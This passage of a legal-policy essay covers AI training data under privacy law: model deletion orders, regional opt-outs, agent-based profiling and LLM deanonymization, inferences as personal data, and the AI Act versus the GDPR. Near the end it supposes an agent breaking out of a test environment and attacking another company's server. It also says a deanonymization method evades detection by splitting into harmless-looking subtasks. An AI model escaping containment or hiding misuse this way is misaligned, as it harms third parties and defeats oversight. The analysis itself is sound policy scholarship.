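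The closest Korean precedent for a language model is the case against Scatter Lab, a start-up that trained a chatbot on private messages between couples and friends. The PIPC fined the company in 2021, and according to Min, the case confirmed that Korean privacy law covers training data.

### What would deletion involve for a general-purpose model?

The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data. If an authority used the same words against a developer that had unlawfully trained a model on Hanna's forum and thousands of similar sites, the order would cover that model even if those sites supplied only part of the training data.

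A developer could feasibly delete its own copies of a model, though there may be many, including backups, smaller versions and snapshots from different stages of training. Withdrawing the model from sale is not enough, because the developer can keep the file. The developer would also have to delete the unlawfully obtained text, or it could train the same model again.

Deletion orders are harder to enforce against fine-tuned versions of a model. If a hospital has tuned the model to sort patients' letters, the tuned version probably still contains most of what the original had memorised. If the developer hosts that version, it can switch it off. If the hospital has its own copy, an order against the developer does not bind the hospital, so the authority would need a second order or a contract that lets the developer demand deletion. The hospital would then have to repeat the tuning on another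 model, although it had done nothing wrong.

It can be unclear whether an order covers models trained on the first model's outputs. Developers often use one model to write or grade practice examples for the next. Under a literal reading of "in part", a single such example would bring the newer model under the order, and then any model trained on that one, even though few of the examples would contain anything about Hanna. A more sensible order would cover a later model only if it could reproduce the unlawfully used data, or if the first model had written a substantial share of its training text.

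Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. The FTC required Rite Aid to tell other companies to delete the images and algorithms they had received, which works when the recipients are known. A developer could take down its own download page and notify the sites that host copies, but it could not notify everyone who already has the file. Deletion would then punish the developer but barely reduce Hanna's exposure.

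### Deterrent or disproportionate?

Supporters of deletion argue that a company that is only fined can keep the profitable result of breaking the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built on improperly obtained data. Min similarly argues that deletion removes "the very asset an AI developer hopes to monetize".

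Suppose a developer expects to earn €1 billion from a model and sees a one-in-five chance of enforcement. The risk of a €50 million fine reduces its expected profit by €10 million, which would hardly change its plans. The risk of losing the model before it has earned anything reduces expected profit by €200 million. That gives the developer a strong reason to check its sources before training and to keep risky data in an add-on that it could delete separately. Min advises companies to keep records that tie each dataset to a legal basis, and to build systems that let engineers remove particular training data or, in extreme cases, delete a whole model.

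Opponents of deletion can argue that any one violation affects little of a general-purpose model. If a thousandth of the training text was unlawful, deleting the model also destroys what it learned from the rest, and its users lose a tool they rely on. Retraining takes months and a great deal of computing power, which a large company can survive but a start-up with one model may not. A penalty this severe may also deter nobody if developers expect authorities to be afraid to impose it, and the outcome in British Columbia and Alberta gives developers some reason to expect that.

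Delay weakens the deterrent in Canada, as it did in Italy. The Canadian findings came 22 months after OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and 13 months after it retired GPT-4. A deletion order would have hurt OpenAI only if it covered those models' successors, and the objection about proportionality is strongest against an order that broad.

Deleting an entire model is easiest to defend when most of its value comes from the unlawful data, as with Everalbum's facial recognition or a chatbot tuned on stolen messages. For a general-purpose model, an authority could instead order the developer to erase the unlawful sources, train the next model without them and withdraw the current one by a fixed date. Developers replace their models regularly, so users would face little disruption. This order would be a weaker deterrent than immediate deletion, but an authority could credibly threaten it.

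### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible violations of consumer protection law. In October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

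Privacy appears to be a minor part of the inquiry, which concentrates on safety incidents. But the FTC could use the privacy policies it requested to look for gaps between what the two companies promised users and how they handle conversations. The Everalbum case began with a similar gap, between what the company had promised its users and what it did with their photos. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of unlawful training or proposed deleting a model, and the inquiry has not yet produced any known change in how they use personal data.

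### Do changes in one country reach users in another?

Some of the changes that authorities obtained reached users worldwide, while others stopped at the border.

| Change | Where authorities pressed for it | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A setting that keeps ChatGPT conversations out of training | Italy, 2023 | OpenAI offered it to users worldwide |
| OpenAI's masking of names and phone numbers before pretraining | Canada, with parallel investigations in Europe | Applies to the models behind ChatGPT, wherever people use it |
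| Meta's direct notices and simpler objection form | EU, 2024 | Brazilians got them only after the ANPD's order |
| DeepSeek's privacy terms for Korea | South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek wrote them as separate provisions for Korea |

Cost largely explains the difference. Training a second frontier model for one country would be extremely expensive, so a change to pretraining usually reaches everyone. Varying notices, forms and privacy terms by country costs a company almost nothing. OpenAI has had a separate privacy policy for Europe since February 2024. Everalbum varied a product setting by location. For almost a year, only people in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington could switch off its facial recognition.

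A company can still extend better terms to another country's users when that country's authority demands them. The ANPD cited Meta's better treatment of Europeans as evidence that Brazilians deserved more, and within two months Meta had agreed to similar notices. The United States had no national authority that could make the same argument under a comparable law. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta was already training on Americans' public posts when its training was suspended in Brazil and on hold in Europe.

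Regional opt-outs also protect people less than they seem to, because everyone's data end up in the same model. Hanna can object to Meta's use of her own posts under European law. But if a cousin in Ohio writes publicly about Hanna's diabetes, her objection will probably not keep that post out of the model her colleagues in Europe use, because the post belongs to an American account.

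## What would full enforcement still leave untouched?

Even if every developer had a valid legal basis, kept unnecessary personal data out of training and honoured every valid erasure request, a stranger could still use an agent to work out that Hanna has diabetes. A model could still do slight harm to large groups of people, or help someone attack a power station. Compliance would also cost some companies more than others.

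### Facts that nobody disclosed

Removing Hanna's post from a model does not stop an agent from finding the post, or other clues about her, on the web. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a few basic details about a person, searches the web and combines what it finds. For 30 volunteers, it found about 68 facts each in six minutes, with an accuracy of 92% according to the volunteers. In a separate test on people with academic profiles, a search cost less than $3 per person.

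Some of these facts did not appear on any page. One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants in two cities. The agent used the times, places and prices to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, where their family home was and roughly how wealthy they were.

Memorisation explains very little of this, since one model found only about three facts per person without web search. Filtering the training data or unlearning would therefore have made little difference. Chen and colleagues tried adding privacy safeguards to the models' instructions, but these had no effect in 15 of 16 tests and blocked only 7% of requests in the other. Removing the information at its source worked better, and some volunteers used the agent's reports to get websites to take down pages about them.

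A username offers Hanna little protection either. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale. The method splits the work into summarising, searching and ranking. These tasks all look harmless, so AI companies would struggle to detect when someone is using the method.

The GDPR applies to an organisation that builds such a profile. A recruiter would need a legal basis and would normally have to tell Hanna. But a neighbour who built one out of curiosity might fall under the household exemption.

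#### Are inferences personal data?

EU case law points in two directions on whether an analysis of a person is that person's personal data. In 2014, the CJEU ruled that the facts about the applicant in an immigration file were personal data but the legal analysis was not, as Mondaq explains. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed, the court held that even the examiner's comments were his personal data, because their content, purpose and effect linked them to him.

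Suppose an employer's tool estimates from a cover letter that Inês, the job applicant, is probably depressed. The estimate meets the 2017 test on all three grounds, because it is about her health, the employer uses it to judge her, and it may keep her from getting the job. Wachter's *Data protection in the age of Big Data* calls the two rulings inconsistent. The later ruling is the better guide here because a ranking of applicants is more like an examiner's comments than like an analysis of immigration law.

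However, the right to correct an assessment is narrow. The CJEU explained that a candidate cannot use it to replace wrong answers, since the errors accurately show what the candidate knew. The candidate could use it if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments did not record what the examiner thought. By the same reasoning, Inês could demand a correction if the tool had scored someone else's letter under her name. She could probably dispute a statement that she has depression, because that is a claim of fact. She would have a much weaker case against a low ranking that accurately recorded a bad judgement.

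Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data because the law protects them less than other personal data. They propose that before a company makes a high-risk inference, it should have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result. An employer, for example, would have to show that the wording of a letter reliably predicts something relevant to the job. Companies would probably object that this exposes trade secrets, an obstacle that Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge.

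Wachter objected that the extra protection for sensitive data depended on whether a company intended to infer something sensitive and had reliable data for doing so. This part of the gap narrowed in 2022, when the CJEU interpreted special category data broadly, as Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* reports. An employer that obeyed the law would need an Article 9 exception to estimate whether Inês is depressed, and would rarely have one.

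Other critics think the definition of personal data is already too broad. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, argues that almost all information may soon relate to somebody through its purpose or effect, so data protection law would apply to almost everything. Nobody could fully comply with such a law, and authorities would have to choose where to enforce it. This is a good reason to limit any new duties to high-risk inferences, as Wachter and Mittelstadt do.

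### Harms too small for anyone to notice

Suppose a ranking tool marks down certain phrases, which lowers each of 100,000 applicants' chances of getting a job by one percentage point. About 1,000 of them miss out on a job they would otherwise have got, but none can tell that the tool was the reason. Refusing consent would not have helped them, because the tool learned the phrases from other people's posts.

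In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue that privacy law relies far too heavily on individual rights, and that consent ignores collective concerns such as harm to marginalised communities. They believe scraping conflicts with nearly every privacy principle, but they oppose a complete ban because search engines, journalists and researchers depend on it. They would allow mass scraping of personal data only when it serves the public interest, with safeguards for individuals, disadvantaged groups and society.

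But much of the GDPR does not depend on complaints. A developer must process personal data fairly, use no more than it needs and assess the risks even if nobody objects. An authority can also investigate on its own initiative, as Italy's Garante did after press reports about ChatGPT. An impact assessment could reveal the harm to the 100,000 applicants before launch if the employer tested the tool on sample letters. Article 35 also requires controllers to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". Solove and Hartzog themselves accept that fairness can protect groups and that the GDPR is flexible enough to take the public interest into account.

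That is a good answer to the problem of missing complaints, but the GDPR gives little weight to people whose data is not used. When a developer balances its interests against those of the people whose posts it uses, Inês is not one of them. The GDPR also does not require anyone to decide whether society is better off with a particular model. A public-interest test would require that, but somebody would have to judge which AI products are worth the intrusion. Solove and Hartzog concede that this would be difficult and contested, and want lawmakers to debate it openly. Legislators are better placed to make that judgement than data protection authorities, which have little experience of weighing a model's wider benefits.

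Data protection can also make group harms harder to detect. To test whether the tool disadvantages people with depression, the employer must know which applicants have it, and Article 9 restricts the use of that information. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. According to Truth on the Market, negotiators agreed in May 2026 to extend this permission beyond the developers of high-risk systems, but only where the data are strictly necessary. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), the law professor Douwe Korff objects that the Act's exceptions for training data weaken the rules on purpose limitation and sensitive data where people need them most. Testing a tool on a few thousand volunteers who had given explicit consent would avoid much of this conflict.

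### Dangers that involve no personal data

A model trained on chemistry papers and computer code could learn to help someone make a poison or hack into a power company. Removing every name from its training data would not reduce that risk. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company's server, the GDPR applies only to the personal data involved. Its data breach rules could cover a leak of customer records but might not cover an attack that stops a factory's machines.

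The AI Act addresses these dangers more directly. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

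| | GDPR | AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | When an organisation processes personal data | When a company puts a model on the EU market |
| Testing before release | Covered if it involves personal data | Largely exempt |
| Who enforces them | National authorities, often under one lead authority | The European Commission |
| Rights for someone like Hanna | Access, correction, erasure and objection | None comparable |
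| Strongest orders | Ban the processing or erase the data | Withdraw or recall the model |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Having one enforcer avoids disputes like the one in Rome over which country could fine OpenAI. The Commission can also act on a model's capabilities without having to prove that the model contains personal data.

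The AI Act's exemption for testing before release is a serious weakness, because an agent may be most dangerous before its developer has finished making it safe. Lawgent reports that Korff sees no justification for exempting tests of general-purpose models. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it ends when an agent reaches someone else's server, though the developer could reply that it never planned a real-world test. The GDPR has no such exemption and applies as soon as a developer collects personal data. It may therefore be the only one of the two laws that clearly applies to an unreleased model, even when privacy is not the main danger.

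The AI Act does not yet help Inês much either. It classifies recruitment tools as high-risk, but the May 2026 agreement postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027.

### Companies that already have the data

Strict rules on scraping could strengthen the largest platforms. Solove and Hartzog warn that a ban would leave smaller companies without enough training data, while platforms could train on what their users had already given them. Requiring consent could have a similar effect, because websites could collect it from their users and sell access to the data to the highest bidder. Reddit began charging for automated access to its posts in 2023, and a large developer can pay such fees more easily than a start-up can. Compliance also has fixed costs, such as legal advice, which costs about the same for a chatbot with 10,000 users as for one with 100 million.

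But authorities can enforce the GDPR against platforms too. A social network that trains on old posts must show that this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, while a scraper may avoid that test. When companies promised Ireland's DPC not to train on private messages, they gave up data that most start-ups could never have obtained. Looser rules, such as those in the Digital Omnibus, would not necessarily help small companies either. Who benefits depends on which practices authorities target, and incumbents would gain the most if authorities were strict about scraping but lenient about platforms' use of their own data.

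### Did the GDPR cost Europe products and investment?

Several studies suggest that the GDPR had economic costs. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy alongside fewer start-ups, less innovation and more concentrated markets. Decarolis and Firullo, in a report published by the law firm Clifford Chance, similarly describe the costs as significant and uneven. Silicon Continent cites research attributing the loss of about a third of available apps to the GDPR. It adds that Facebook and Google gained market share, although these effects lessened over time. The number of lost apps does not show how much users lost, because some of the apps may have had few users or depended on misusing data.

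Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied start-up funding from 2014 to 2019. They compared the change in investment in data-heavy European industries with the change in other European industries, then compared that difference with the same difference in the United States. This helps to separate the GDPR's effect from trends across Europe or across data-heavy industries. They found a relative fall of 19.2% in funding rounds that had American investors but no EU ones. For example, if such rounds would otherwise have grown from 100 to 150, they would have reached only about 121.

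This is good evidence that the GDPR discouraged some foreign investment in young companies. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the data end three years before ChatGPT appeared. Many of the start-ups probably handled their own customers' data, whereas an AI developer that scrapes the web faces different legal problems. Such a developer also needs far more computing power and capital, which may be harder to find in Europe for reasons unrelated to privacy. The results cannot show how many AI companies the GDPR prevented, or whether Europe would have more leading developers without it.

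Who pays for the research matters too. CNIL (2025) argues that a valid study needs a policy that has reached its full effect, a realistic comparison with what would have happened without it, and independent assessors. These standards are sensible, though the CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has an interest in the result. Jia and colleagues disclose that two of them received support from an organisation called Data Catalyst. That does not invalidate their method, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the analysis.

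Delayed launches are more direct evidence about AI. Data protection authorities caused Bard's month-long delay, ChatGPT's four-week absence from Italy and Meta's 11-month pause in training. These interruptions hurt users and companies, though all three were temporary. In 2024, Apple also held back its new AI features from iPhones in the EU, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Counting every late launch as an effect of the GDPR would wrongly include Apple's delay, and it would miss products that companies never announced.

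Launch dates in Britain offer a partial check on whether data protection law delays products, because the UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but is not subject to the Digital Markets Act or the AI Act. If a product reaches Britain months before France, the wording of the GDPR is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, although stricter enforcement in the EU could be. If both countries get it long after the United States, data protection becomes a more plausible explanation. Researchers would still need the companies' internal records to rule out other reasons, such as translation or a shortage of computing power.
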